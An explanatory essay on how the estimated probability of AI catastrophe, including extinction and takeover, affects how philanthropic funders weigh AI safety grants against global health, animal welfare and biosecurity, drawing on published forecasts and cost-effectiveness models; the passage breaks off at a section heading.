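# How the estimated level of AI catastrophe risk shapes the division of philanthropic money among causes

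## What funders compare, and how likely they think AI catastrophe is

Cause prioritization means dividing charitable money among different problems, rather than choosing the best charity within one of them. A foundation with no fixed field of interest faces this choice directly. People discuss it most around the effective altruism movement, where funders divide much of their money among four causes. AI safety funding pays for research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from doing great harm. Global health funding pays for vaccines, bednets and similar programmes in poor countries. Animal welfare funding mostly supports campaigns against factory farming, and biosecurity funding supports preparation for pandemics, especially engineered ones.

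Researchers can measure how many children die with and without bednets, but nobody can measure the effect of a grant to prevent AI catastrophe in the same way. AI catastrophe here means human extinction or permanent loss of human control caused by advanced AI. Such a grant does good only if the catastrophe would otherwise have happened, so a funder comparing it with bednets needs to know the risk level, which is the estimated probability of AI catastrophe over a stated period, before any extra spending.

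### The next dollar and the funding bar

A funder with a fixed budget that can give to any of the four causes should compare their marginal cost-effectiveness, meaning the good that the next dollar does in each. Average cost-effectiveness can mislead. A vaccination programme may have done a lot of good with its first $10 million because it started in crowded towns, but have only remote villages left to reach. As money flows into a cause, its most cost-effective opportunities run out, so the funder does more good by moving money from the cause where the last dollar does least to the one where it does most, until the last dollar does equal good in every cause. That shared level is the funding bar, the lowest marginal cost-effectiveness at which the funder will still make a grant.

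In July 2026, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) halved the bar for its global health and wellbeing grants, mainly because it expects more money to be available in future (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). Each dollar must now do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. In health, a grant meets the bar if it saves a year of healthy life for $100, up from $50 under the old bar. Together, these conditions imply that the funder values a year of healthy life the same as $100,000 in that person's hands.

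By ordinary standards, $100 is very little to spend on a healthy year of life. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide to causes by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that the UK's National Health Service and many US agencies will spend over $30,000 on an extra healthy year, while the evaluator GiveWell has found charities that can save a child's life for $3,000. If that child lives another 60 healthy years, each year costs $50 and the grant clears the bar. An AI safety programme costing $1 billion would have to save 10 million healthy life-years in expectation (the average over possible futures, weighted by their probability) to meet the bar. Coefficient Giving set this bar for global health and wellbeing, so it is only a yardstick for AI.

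Comparing animal causes with human ones takes a further step, because there is no settled way to convert a hen's year outside a cage into healthy human years. *Introducing Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Prioritization Series*, a Substack post by amarcusdavis for a research group that builds models of this kind, lists such moral weights among the hardest parts of the comparison.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

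Funders seldom have a cost-effectiveness estimate for a whole cause, so they split the question into easier ones: how big the problem is, how readily it yields to effort, and how little others already do about it. Written as ratios, these multiply to the quantity the funder wants:

good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

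The ratios on the right are, in order, scale, tractability and neglectedness. Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, leaving good done per extra dollar. The formula is an identity, so it is always true, but people can put wrong numbers into it.

The risk level affects the scale factor, which is the good that solving the whole problem would do. For AI catastrophe, scale is the risk level R times the value V that would be lost. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that V is 10 billion healthy life-years and R is 1%. Solving the problem entirely would then save 100 million healthy life-years in expectation. Suppose also that the field spends $500 million a year, and that spending 1% more removes 0.1% of the existing risk. The extra $5 million would save 100,000 healthy life-years in expectation, or $50 each, which is within a funding limit of $100. If R were 0.1%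 and nothing else changed, the same grant would cost $500 per healthy life-year and exceed the limit. If R were 10%, it would cost $5.

The estimated risk of AI catastrophe can decide where a grant goes if the other factors stay the same, but they may change with the estimate. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely often thinks so because the problem is hard, and should then expect each dollar to achieve less.

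Neglectedness is the easiest factor to quantify, since it is one divided by current spending. By 80,000 Hours' totals, philanthropists spend about $400 million a year against factory farming and about $1 billion on pandemic prevention, so an extra $1 million adds 0.25% to the first and 0.1% to the second. Governments spend just under $200 billion on overseas aid, so $1 million adds about 0.0005%. For AI, 80,000 Hours counts people instead of money. Probably around 1,000 work on alignment and control, so one more adds 0.1%.

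Rethink Priorities objects that this method rates broad, mixed fields. As amarcusdavis points out, a cause can do well on all three counts and still contain projects that achieve nothing or make things worse. This is a fair objection to ranking causes with the formula. It is a weaker objection to applying the formula to a single grant, using that grant's own tractability, which is how the risk level affects an actual funding decision.

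### Published estimates of the risk level

The best-known early attempt at careful estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were domain experts and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, nearly eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% and 1%, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

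Track records don't show which group to believe. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on them. Those questions covered topics such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy and carbon capture (Forecasting Research Institute, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*), and accuracy on them is weak evidence of accuracy about 2100.

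The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI examined their disagreement. The concerned participants gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. But the two groups came close to agreeing on the likelihood of a broader set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, so much of their disagreement was about how soon the harm would come and how severe it would be.

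AI researchers tend to give higher estimates than superforecasters. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 answered a question about how likely AI progress was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, with no time period specified. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Other respondents saw different wordings, and the median was 5% for every version except one, where it was 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

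That steadiness is somewhat reassuring, but people are poor at expressing small probabilities. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, respondents who stated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. Respondents asked to fill in "1 in X" gave a median about 750,000 times lower. The choice between the researchers' median and mean also matters, because a funder who uses the mean gets a scale factor three times as large as one who uses the median.

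The newer estimates were made in different ways. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a panel survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, held in May and June. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's reasons and revise their answers. Two safety researchers also gave personal figures in public. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave his in a statement reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026), and Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, gave his in a November interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

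| Source | Outcome | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | AI catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | AI progress to 2030 is slow | 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | Same | By 2100 | AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 10% |
| Saeri and colleagues, expert mean | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, from dangerous AI capabilities | Late 2025 to late 2030 | No additional AI-specific safeguards | 21.5% |
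| Maxwell, on Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Without proper safeguards | 10% |
| Patel, on Christiano | AI takes over or disempowers humanity | One year | Developers do not all race ahead without precautions | Nearer 10% than 1% |

The figure of 10% appears often in this literature and means something different nearly every time. In CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), Hubinger puts the chance at more than 10%. Spread evenly, a 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year. Christiano's figure for a single year is several times that annual rate, but it covers takeover, a wider outcome than extinction. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that in a lecture that month Christiano defined takeover as AI systems being in control as humans are now, with people powerless to stop them, and called it "reasonably likely" that many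 would die.

The Delphi figure is less alarming than it looks beside the others because its threshold for "catastrophic" is low. One million deaths, roughly 0.01% of humanity, would qualify, and financial loss alone could too. A funder would therefore be wrong to multiply 21.5% by the value of the whole human future.

Older lists of personal estimates are even harder to use. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects such estimates, including Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% and Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9%, but notes that many of these people give no time frame and that "doom" can mean extinction, disempowerment or something looser.

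Estimates also depend on who answers. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean of 50.5% to a question adapted from the 2023 researchers' survey, about three times the researchers' mean, but people who attend such events are likely to be worried already. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the researchers' question and concluded that their answers probably reflect the published polls rather than provide independent estimates.

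### Turning a published figure into a risk level

Differences in the conditions that estimates assume are the easiest to correct for. In the forecasting panel's rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030; in the slow one, it remains a capable assistant. The panel's median risk estimates are 10% for the rapid scenario and 2% for the slow one. A funder who gives the rapid scenario a 25% chance, and treats everything else as slow, gets 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4% by 2100. This is rough, since medians cannot strictly be averaged this way and progress could fall between the two scenarios.

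Much of the public argument about AI concerns how much weight to give the rapid scenario. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, grants that AI has made extraordinary advances in his field but denies that they show a capacity for self-sustaining improvement without human direction. A funder persuaded by him might put the rapid scenario at 10%, which lowers the sum to 2.8%. At 75%, the sum rises to 8%. Disagreement about speed therefore changes this estimate by less than a factor of three, so the much wider gap between the concerned and the sceptical must come mostly from different expectations about what powerful AI will do once it exists.

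Estimates that assume artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives need a different multiplier. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. With that multiplier, a 10% risk given AGI this century becomes an overall risk of 8%, if the risk without AGI is close to zero. Estimates that assume no proper safeguards also have to be lowered, because funders need a risk estimate that accounts for the safety work others will do anyway. Nobody has published a good multiplier for that adjustment.

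Estimating the risk of extinction takes more guesswork. The 2022 tournament used the same threshold for catastrophe as the newer panel, the death of over 10% of people within five years. Its medians for all causes were 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction among experts, and 9% and 1% among superforecasters, so both groups put extinction at between about a ninth and a third of the probability of catastrophe. Applied to the 4% above, those ratios give an extinction risk from AI of roughly 0.4% to 1.2% by 2100, though AI may not kill in the same proportions as wars and pandemics. Neither figure includes a takeover that most people survive. A funder who counts permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe has to add that risk separately, and the tournament's medians can't be used to estimate it.

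## From the level of risk to the risk that a grant removes

A funder who settles on a risk level of 4% by 2100 still doesn't know what an AI safety grant is worth. Most of that risk will remain whatever the funder does, and the grant does good only through the part it takes away. Let P be the risk level without the grant, P′ the level with it, and V, as before, the value at stake. The expected good done is

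(P − P′) × V

A grant that cuts a 0.2% risk to 0.1% removes 10 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of risk, which may be worth a great deal if V is large, while a grant that leaves a 50% risk at 50% removes none. The risk level matters to the funder only if P − P′, the reduction in risk, changes with P, and that depends on how spending affects the risk.

### Absolute and relative reduction

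"A 20% reduction in risk" can be relative or absolute, and *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) defines both. A relative reduction of f takes the original risk r to (1 − f)r, so a 20% relative reduction takes a 10% risk to 8%. An absolute reduction of f takes r to r − f, so a 20% absolute reduction takes a 30% risk to 10%. A relative reduction of f is therefore an absolute reduction of f × r, and reading a relative figure as an absolute one inflates it by a factor of 1/r. The error is small when r is close to 1, but it is tenfold at a 10% risk and a hundredfold at 1%.

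Published figures can be ambiguous enough to allow this error. 80,000 Hours once estimated that another $100 million a year could reduce AI risk by 1%. In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, Lifland (2022) was unsure whether this meant a relative or an absolute reduction. He assumed it was relative, with 30 years of spending and a 10% risk level. On those assumptions, $3 billion removes 10 basis points of risk, or about 3.3 per billion dollars. If the 1% was absolute, the same money removes 100 basis points, or about 33 per billion.

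A forum post of April 2026, *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, has a similar problem. Its middle estimate is a 50% chance that five years of research by the whole field cuts the risk by 5%. The post multiplies this by all the years of life at stake without including a risk level, which treats the 5% as an absolute reduction and credits the field with 250 basis points in expectation. If the 5% was meant as a share of a 10% risk, the right figure is 25 basis points.

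### Three models of how risk responds to money

The simplest assumption, which the earlier $5 million example relied on, is that a given sum removes a fixed share of whatever risk there is. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) estimates that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent catastrophe in at least 1% of the scenarios where it would otherwise happen. The paper applies this share to a deliberately low risk of 0.1% over the coming century, so the $1 billion removes at least 0.1 basis points. The same share would be 1 basis point if the risk were 1%, and 10 basis points if it were 10%, so the risk removed is proportional to the level of risk. The 1% share is a judgement, since Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists to guide such estimates.

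There is a decent argument that a grant removes a fixed share of the risk. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (Howes, 2020) discusses a model in which a disaster causes extinction only if it starts, then spreads, then overcomes the last defences. The probability of extinction is the product of the probabilities at each stage, so halving any one of them halves the probability of extinction. For AI, the stages might be that someone builds a system powerful enough to be dangerous, that the system pursues goals nobody intended, and that people fail to stop it. A grant that makes the last stage 1% less likely removes 1% of the total risk, however likely the other stages are.

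Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk*, builds the fixed share into an economic model. With slightly simplified notation, the risk after spending x is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−ax)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the largest share of that risk that spending could remove, and a measures how effective the spending is. The risk removed is φδ₀(1 − e^(−ax)), which is proportional to δ₀. In his baseline, the starting risk is 1% and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a full year of US GDP would remove half of that removable part, or 25 basis points.

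The best budget does not rise in proportion to the risk. Valuing an American life at $10 million, Jones finds that the United States should spend 8.3% of GDP a year for ten years if the risk is 0.5%, 15.8% if it is 1%, and 23.2% if it is 2%. At 0.1% it should spend nothing, because even the first dollar costs more than the benefit it brings. By his approximate formula, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about a third of 1%. A change in the risk level can therefore change the best budget a great deal near that cut-off and much less above it.

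A grant might instead remove a fixed absolute amount of risk, in which case its value doesn't depend on the level of risk. Suppose one funder puts the total risk at 10% and another at 1%, but both see a 0.2% chance of catastrophe from criminals stealing a powerful model. A grant that halves this chance removes about 10 basis points for either funder, because they disagree only about routes to catastrophe that the grant doesn't affect. The fixed-amount assumption fails when the total risk is smaller than that amount, since a grant can't remove 10 basis points from a risk of 5. A funder makes the same assumption by starting from a rule such as "a billion dollars buys one basis point" and never connecting it to a risk level, so changes in that funder's estimate of P don't change the grant's value.

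The last model uses odds, the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't. A 10% risk has odds of 1 to 9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, ln(P/(1 − P)). Suppose catastrophe happens unless the quality of safety research passes some threshold, the quality is uncertain, and money raises its average. If the uncertainty follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with fairly fat tails, then a given increase in average quality lowers the log-odds of catastrophe by the same amount wherever the threshold lies. A pessimist who thinks the threshold is far above present research and an optimist who thinks researchers will easily pass it can therefore agree about how much a grant lowers the log-odds.

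They can still disagree about how much risk it removes. If a grant lowers the log-odds by a small amount s, the probability falls by about

s × P(1 − P)

because P(1 − P) is the slope of the curve that turns log-odds back into probability. It is largest at P = 50%, where it equals 0.25, and it is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%.

The table shows how many basis points of risk $1 billion removes under each model. The numbers are invented and chosen so that the models give the same result at a 10% risk level.

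| Risk level | Fixed share (1% of the risk) | Fixed amount | Fixed shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 10 (all of it) | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 50 | 10 | 28 |
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| 99% | 99 | 10 | 1.1 |

Up to a risk of about 10%, the fixed share and the log-odds shift give nearly the same answer, because 1 − P is close to 1. The choice between them therefore hardly matters for most published risk estimates, but it matters a lot for a funder who thinks catastrophe is likely. At a risk of 90%, $1 billion raises humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe from 10% to 10.9% under the fixed-share model and to 10.1% under the log-odds model. The second figure seems more believable, since people who put the risk at 90% rarely think that a billion dollars would improve humanity's chances by almost a tenth. Under the log-odds model, a funder whose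 estimate rises from 50% to 90% should expect the same grant to remove about a third as much risk as before. At 99%, it removes one twenty-fifth as much as at 50%.

The exact shape of the curve is chosen for convenience. Howes says he has no good case for using log-odds to compare ways of reducing extinction risk, and quotes a statistician's warning that their popularity doesn't show that they describe the world better than the alternatives. With a normal curve, the risk removed is 6.6 times as large at the 10% level as at the 1% level, compared with 9.1 times with the logistic curve. The peak at 50% depends less on the choice of curve, because any symmetrical curve with a single hump produces it.

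### When a high estimate means a hard problem

Each of these models varies the level of risk but holds constant how the risk responds to funding. In practice, the same beliefs often determine both. Someone who gives a high estimate because the technical problem looks nearly impossible has little reason to fund safety research. The same is true of someone who gives a low estimate because they think AI companies have strong incentives to solve the problem without charitable help.

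Suppose there are three kinds of possible futures. Safe ones go well without an extra $1 billion grant, lost ones go badly even with it, and in open ones the grant lowers the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 49%. The grant therefore reduces risk only in the open futures.

| Funder | Safe | Open | Lost | Risk level | Basis points removed by $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 10% | 5% | 10% | 10 |
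| B | 5% | 10% | 85% | 90% | 10 |
| C | 80% | 20% | 0% | 10% | 20 |

Funders A and B should value the grant equally even though their risk estimates differ by a factor of nine. C has the same estimate as A but should value the grant twice as highly. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined* applies related reasoning to a different question, whether a civilisation that survives goes on to do well. It considers many copies of today's civilisation with slightly different starting conditions, and uses the fraction that flourish by default as a guide to tractability. If nearly every copy ends the same way, a donor can probably do little to change the outcome.

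The assumptions behind a risk estimate can matter more than its size. Suppose two funders both put the risk at 9%. One thinks powerful AI has only a 10% chance of arriving this century but would cause catastrophe 90% of the time. The other thinks it has a 90% chance of arriving and would cause catastrophe 10% of the time. Safety research helps only if powerful AI arrives. If a grant lowers the log-odds of catastrophe in that case by the same small amount for both funders, the risk it removes is proportional to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009 for the first and 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081 for the second. The second funder should therefore expect the grant to remove nine times as much risk.

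This example also shows that two kinds of doubt about AI risk affect the value of a safety grant differently. Doubt that powerful AI will arrive reduces the value in proportion, because the grant does not affect whether it arrives. Doubt that safety is hard has a less predictable effect, because it changes the estimate for the stage that the grant is meant to influence.

The same is true of budgets in Jones's model. Spending depends on δ₀ × φ, the risk level times the share of it that money can remove, so doubling the risk level and halving the removable share leaves the budget unchanged. His simulations vary the two quantities independently, each over its own range, so they leave out the possibility that the worst risks are also the least removable. The model recommends spending 16.9% of GDP a year if the danger is five years away, which removes 22 basis points of risk, and 10.2% a year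 if it is twenty years away, which removes 38. A funder whose estimate is high because AI is advancing fast should expect to have less time to reduce the risk.

People who are pessimistic about the risk are not always pessimistic about tractability, though. Lifland has seen people he respects who work on AI risk give much higher estimates of what the work achieves than 80,000 Hours did. He discounts these estimates, partly because believing in one's own work helps motivation and partly because people who think the work is useless tend not to take it up. A funder who relies on the same specialists for both risk and tractability may get two high estimates with the same bias.

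### Published guesses of basis points per billion dollars

The level of risk alone doesn't determine a grant's value, so funders need to estimate how much the grant would reduce that risk. The usual unit is basis points of catastrophe risk removed per billion dollars. Most published figures are guesses, and many refer to existential risk from any cause, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

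The best-known figure comes from an informal discussion. In *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021), the forum user Linch asked what funders should pay to remove one basis point of existential risk. Linch was comfortable with $100 million (10 basis points per billion dollars) and leaned weakly against paying $1 billion (1 basis point per billion) without more research. Linch reached these prices by recalling a project that people had first rejected and later supported, then adjusting for personal optimism and for the money likely to become available.

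Other people replied with prices from $34 million to $20 billion and beyond, but they were answering different questions. One assumed that grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks, do 10 to 100 times as much good as global health grants, and worked backwards to $34 million to $340 million, but called the method wrong in the same reply. Another multiplied 7 billion people by 0.01% and by $5,000 a life to reach $3.5 billion, which is what a basis point might be worth rather than what one costs. The $20 billion figure came from Coefficient Giving, which had modelled research on faster responses to new pathogens and meant the result as a cautious floor on cost-effectiveness. Its staff thought that work on AI did better.

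Linch added a warning in September 2022 that the numbers were "relatively off-the-cuff and very not robust", that basis points probably cost more than the original answer implied, and that too many later decisions might rely on that answer. Lifland had already used Linch's range as the funding bar in his comparison of causes that year.

A second approach divides the cost of the AI safety field by an estimate of the existential risk it has removed. Sempere wrote *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* for the charity evaluator SoGive and published it on the forum some years later. He assumed that the field has removed between 0.01% and 2% of existential risk, that it contains 300 to 10,000 people, and that each has cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year for three to seven years. These assumptions give $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, with a median of about $27 million.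 Sempere chose the upper limit of 2% because 5% seemed definitely too high, and this choice accounts for much of the range. SoGive's editors thought the field might have removed more than 2%. Sempere said its total effect could also be negative, since warnings about powerful AI may have encouraged people to build it.

Dividing the total effect by total cost also gives an average, but a funder needs to know the effect of the next dollar. A comment on Taylor (2022), *Expected impact of a career in AI safety*, makes this objection, arguing that halving the number of researchers from 1,000 to 500 would probably reduce the chance of averting disaster by much less than half. A comment on Lifland's post estimates that returns are 10 to 100 times lower after the first billion or so. Diminishing returns seem the safer default, but returns could also increase. *Existential risk*, another forum post,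 argues that research might achieve little until there is enough of it to act on, which would make the money that crosses that threshold extremely valuable.

Laura Duffy's 2023 report for Rethink Priorities instead estimates what a $100 million project might do, allowing for failure and harm. Each of its twelve scenarios sets the chance that the project has any effect, the chance that the effect is good, the size of the harm if it backfires, and the basis points of risk removed if it succeeds. In one scenario, success removes 0.5 to 5 basis points per billion, the project has a 90% chance of an effect, and the effect is good 90% of the time, which gives an expected reduction of 1.6 basis points. If the effect is good only 55% of the time, the expected reduction falls to 0.8. It ranges from 0.2 to 7.2 across the nine scenarios that Duffy considers plausible or at least possible. She judges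 the other three implausible because they assume that success would remove at least 50 basis points per billion, which she says is outside the range that researchers in the field give.

Newer estimates are no firmer. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, posted in 2026 by a university student, assumes that each doubling of the research done so far removes 5% of the remaining risk, and says that nobody has measured this. The student estimates that the field has done about 15,000 researcher-years of work. Doubling that would cost roughly $1 billion to $2.3 billion at Sempere's cost per person, so if the risk is 10%, the model implies that each billion dollars would lower it by 22 to 48 basis points.

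Because the student's post assumes that a grant removes a fixed share of the risk, any error in the risk level changes the risk removed by the same factor. The post used a catastrophe risk of 0.75%, which it attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety, but the group's published figure was 25%. Correcting this multiplies the risk removed by 33. The student now endorses the post only as a demonstration of what sceptical assumptions imply, so its result deserves little weight. The April 2026 post is also imprecise. In its low case, the field has a 1% chance of cutting the risk by 1% in twenty years, an expected effect 250 times smaller than in the middle case.

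| Source | Method | Basis points per $1 billion | Risk level assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill | Judgement, meant as a minimum | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Linch | Feel for past grants | 1 to 10 | None stated |
| Lifland | 80,000 Hours' figure, read as relative | 3.3 | 10% |
| Sempere | Field's total effect divided by its cost | 0.8 to 560 | None stated |
| Rethink Priorities | Scenarios that allow for harm | 0.2 to 7.2 | None stated |
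| Student's model, 2026 | 5% of the risk per doubling of research | 22 to 48 | 10% |
| Forum post, April 2026 | Guess at the field's total effect, costed at Sempere's rates | 0.03 to 290 | None stated |
| Jones | Illustrative baseline for a whole economy | 0.0008 | 1% |

Jones's figure is so low because it averages over a year of US GDP, about $31 trillion at the value Stanford GSB (2026) gives. Even his first dollar removes less than 1.5 times as much risk as the average one, so the model assumes that money is very ineffective at reducing risk, yet its baseline recommendation is still to spend almost $5 trillion a year. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* gives a similarly wide range for extinction from all causes, at $1.1 billion to $3.5 trillion a year per basis point. Some figures also concern this century, while others are given without a period. This matters because, as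 Thorstad shows, a small-looking cut in the risk over all future time can require a very large cut in the risk per century.

Better estimates may not come soon. In a September 2025 comment on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell*, Claire Zabel wrote that AI changes much faster than global health, so estimates need more frequent updating and each one is less useful. In April 2026 a member of the funding platform Manifund wrote there that Manifund had analysed the cost-effectiveness of AI safety YouTube channels and had no similar work under way.

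A funder can catch some mistakes in these guesses by checking them against a risk level. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, or 38 basis points. At Sempere's median price of $27 million per basis point, $1 billion would remove 37 basis points, nearly all of that risk. A funder who accepts the superforecasters' estimate has to reject that price or suppose that the money mostly reduces the risk of outcomes other than extinction. Sempere's price also isn't tied to a risk level, so it can't be adjusted exactly for a funder who starts from a lower one. Lifland's estimate of 3.3 basis points per $1 billion is tied to a risk level, and it falls to 1.3 at a 4% risk, provided that the same money still removes the same share of the risk.

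## Who is counted among the losses: people alive now, the next generations, the far future

V, the value that a catastrophe would destroy, depends on whose losses the funder counts. Some funders count only people alive now, some add the next few generations, and some count everyone who might ever live. Counting everyone can make V more than 20,000 times as large as counting only people alive now, so the choice changes how much the risk level matters. Extinction is the simplest case to value, because a takeover that leaves people alive causes losses other than lost years of life.

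### People alive now

About 8.2 billion people are alive, with about 40 years left on average, so they would lose about 330 billion life-years if extinction came tomorrow. If $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, as in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, it would lower a 10% risk by 0.1 percentage points and save 330 million life-years in expectation, at $3 each. A life-year would cost $30 if the risk were 1%, and $300 if it were 0.1%. The spending would meet Coefficient Giving's bar of $100 per life-year at a risk of about 0.3% or more.

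That break-even point is close to the median superforecaster's estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, which gives a cost of $80 and just meets the bar. The median expert's 3% gives $10. But those forecasts run to 2100, and many people alive today will have died of other causes by then. Suppose that people's remaining years are spread evenly between 0 and 80. Extinction in 20 years would then cost them an average of 22.5 years each, and extinction in 40 years would cost them 10. If extinction is equally likely in every year to 2100, the average loss is about 14 years instead of 40, and every cost rises nearly threefold. The superforecaster's estimate then gives about $220, which misses the bar, while the expert's gives $28 and still meets it. A funder who counts only people alive now therefore needs to know how the risk is spread over time as well as how large it is.

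Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, made a similar calculation and got a mean cost of $9,200 per life-year, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000. His inputs look much the same. He counted 7.6 billion people with 32.5 years left, or 247 billion life-years, put the extinction risk at 1% over the century, and assumed that $1 billion a year would remove 1% of it. But each $1 billion protects people for only one year, so it removes about a hundredth as much risk as a one-off payment that takes 1% off the whole century's risk. A hundred times $30 is $3,000, about what his central figures give, and averaging over his uncertainty about the inputs raises the mean to $9,200.

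Which version suits AI depends on how long the danger lasts. If a 10% risk falls entirely within one decade, and the field must spend $1 billion a year throughout that decade to remove 1% of the risk, each life-year saved costs $30. That is ten times what it would cost if a single $1 billion payment were enough, but it still meets the bar.

Lewis concluded that reducing extinction risk is cost-effective even if only people alive now count. He wanted to correct the belief that it is worthless unless future people count. He judged it better than extra health spending in rich countries, though probably worse than the best global health charities. Converting his life-years to healthy ones would not change this much, since even halving them would require the average survivor to live with a condition about as bad as blindness or major depression.

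In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, Lifland estimates that reducing the risk of nuclear war would cost $1,250 per life saved, or about $30 per life-year if each person has 40 years left. He assumes a 40% chance of war in the next 100 years, 5 billion deaths, and a cost of $25 billion to remove 1% of the risk. This is cheaper than the $3,000 that GiveWell's best charities need to save a life, but only by a factor of 2.4, which is a thin margin for inputs this rough.

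Governments value lives far more highly than philanthropists can afford to, so saving the same number of people justifies much more public spending. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit test that US agencies use for safety rules. They combine the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war) into a 17% risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people, or about 1.85% per decade. They propose a ten-year programme against all three dangers, costing less than $400 billion, of which AI safety and governance might take up to $10 billion.

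They estimate that the programme would cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving about 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, and discount by 7% a year for ten years, which gives a benefit of $646 billion. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans alive today, so the programme would be worth $517 billion even counting only them.

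The cut of 0.1 points is a fixed amount, so it doesn't change with the estimate for AI. If the programme instead removed a fixed share of the risk, and Ord's figure for AI were 1%, the decade's risk would fall to about 0.9% and the benefit to about $320 billion, which is less than the cost. But Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic, and if that cut were scaled down in the same way, the benefit would still be about four times the cost. A tenfold overestimate of AI risk would therefore push the benefit below the cost only on their most cautious assumptions.

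This test is much easier to pass than a philanthropic funder's. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, so spending $400 billion to do it would cost $80,000 per life. If the same money cut the risk by 0.5 points, each life would still cost $16,000, about five times what GiveWell's best charities need to save one.

Jones also starts from what Americans would pay for their own safety. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each of them, more than a year's GDP per person. As a check, he notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%. His baseline budget is 15.8% of GDP a year, and he also ran 10 million simulations that vary the risk and the other inputs.

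| Simulation | Average best budget, share of GDP a year | Runs in which the best budget is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Risk between 0% and 2%, only people alive now count | 8.1% | 33.1% |
| Risk between 0% and 10%, only people alive now count | 20.7% | 12.8% |
| Risk between 0% and 2%, one future generation also counts | 18.4% | 15.0% |

The runs with a budget of zero are those in which the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. Jones values the life of someone not yet born twice as much as the remaining life of an average American, so counting one future generation as large as the present one triples V, the value of the lives at stake. That raises the average budget nearly as much as increasing the average risk from 1% to 5%.

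### The next few generations

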